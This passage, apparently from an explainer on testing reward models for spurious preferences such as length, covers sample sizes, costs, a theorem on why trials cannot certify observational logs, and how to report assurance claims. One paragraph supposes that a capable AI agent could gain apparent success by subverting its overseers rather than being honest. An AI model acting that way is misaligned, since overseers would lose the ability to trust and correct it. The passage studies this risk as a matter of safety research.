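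Hwang and colleagues generated all the reasons automatically, and in the cube tests the reason was always the true cause. People's explanations are less dependable. A lawyer who is swayed by length may sincerely say that the longer memo was more thorough. A stated reason is a person's report of the cause, so collecting it doesn't turn observational data into experimental data. It could still reveal a confounder that the log doesn't record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest using people's explanations to infer what each user was trying to achieve, and an explanation that mentions a medical practice would also identify the user as an expert.

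### Cost, sample size and who takes part

Experiments disrupt the service and cost money, so they are usually small. With n independent judgments of rewritten pairs, a conventional 5% significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a preference that differs from an even split by about

140 / √n percentage points

An experiment with 500 judgments can reliably detect a preference only if it is at least 6.3 percentage points from an even split. In the Monday experiment, a split of 51.9% to 48.1% was enough to affect training, and detecting a true preference of that size would take about 5,400 judgments. At a dollar or more per judgment, testing thirty features separately at that scale would cost over $160,000. Varying several features independently in the same pairs would cost less, but it makes the rewriting harder. Repeated judgments by the same few people add less information than these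 figures assume, because those people's tastes stay the same.

Checking whether a reward model responds to a feature takes much less work than collecting human judgments, because the developer only has to score both versions of each answer with the model. Human judgments are still needed to find out whether the model's response to the feature is justified.

Randomising within a group also doesn't show how people outside it would respond. If the chatbot site ran its experiment only on medical experts, 80% would prefer the jargon, compared with 40% of all users. Paid raters, volunteers and users who agree to take part in tests can all differ from everyone else in ways that affect the results.

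A rewriting experiment can measure only the features somebody thought to vary. Ties can correct for spurious features nobody thought of, but only if those features differ within the tied pairs. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* gives an example in which missing a feature would matter a great deal. During training, an AI agent may usually look most successful when it acts helpfully and honestly. With more ability and freedom, it could gain new ways to look successful without being honest, such as subverting its overseers. Until then, tests of its ordinary behaviour may never separate apparent success from honesty. Ties would help only if they included equally good actions that differ in how successful they look, and a developer who didn't suspect the problem might not include any.

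### Why a trial cannot certify a log

Even if the results of one trial agree with the log, a company can't, in general, trust the log from then on to show the effect for every kind of user. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*.

Let the bias for users of type x be

Δ(x) = true effect for type x − effect estimated from the log for type x

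The company wants to certify that Δ(x) lies within chosen limits for essentially every type. Suppose a test wrongly certifies a bad log at most 5% of the time. The theorem shows that the test also certifies a good log at most 5% of the time, so it is no better than approving logs at random.

The proof compares two logs. In the first, the bias is within the limits for everyone. The second is the same except for a spike, a very large bias for one tiny group of users. The group can be so small that the trial almost certainly includes none of its members. For example, a trial of 500 users has a 95% chance of missing a group that makes up one in 10,000. Data from the trial then look the same in both cases, so any test that usually approves the good log will usually approve the bad one too.

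A trial can still give the company good evidence that the log is biased, for example by finding an effect of 40% where the log shows 65%. Fawkes and colleagues explain that a trial can put a lower limit on the strength of confounding, but can't give an informative upper limit without further assumptions. This undermines the proposal mentioned earlier to assume that there are no unmeasured confounders when a comparison with a trial finds no significant difference.

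Despite the theorem, a trial can still check the log's average to within a margin of error when the outcome is a share between 0% and 100%, because a spike in a tiny group then barely changes the average over all users. Fawkes and colleagues also develop a method that rules out spikes by assuming that the bias changes smoothly from one type of user to the next. In a simulation designed to satisfy this assumption, their 95% intervals contained the true effect about 79% of the time, which is short of the intended 95% but much better than the 30% a leading alternative achieved.

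For the same reason, pooling a log with a trial can bias estimates for rare kinds of prompt, even if the trial determines the log's weight. The trial can't rule out errors for people or prompts it didn't include.

### What an assurance claim should state

If a developer reports only that "we tested our reward model for length bias", readers can't tell which of the experiments above the developer ran, if any. A useful report includes what the developer randomised, across which people and prompts, which outcome they measured, and how small an effect the test could have detected.

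In an invented example, a company draws 5,400 prompts at random from last month's single-turn requests in English. It writes two answers to each prompt, one 30% longer but with the same facts, and shows each pair in random order to a different randomly chosen user. The users pick the longer version 50.6% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49.3% to 51.9%. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 51.9%.

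Readers can tell from this that the result measures immediate preference, not whether the answer helped, and that it doesn't extend to other languages or longer conversations. They can also judge whether the experiment could detect a small enough effect. If the true preference for the longer answer were 51.9%, the upper end of the interval, training with β at 0.1 could roughly double the odds of that answer, as in the calculation for the Monday experiment. A company that plans to train heavily on the reward therefore needs a larger experiment than one that only wants to describe what its users like.
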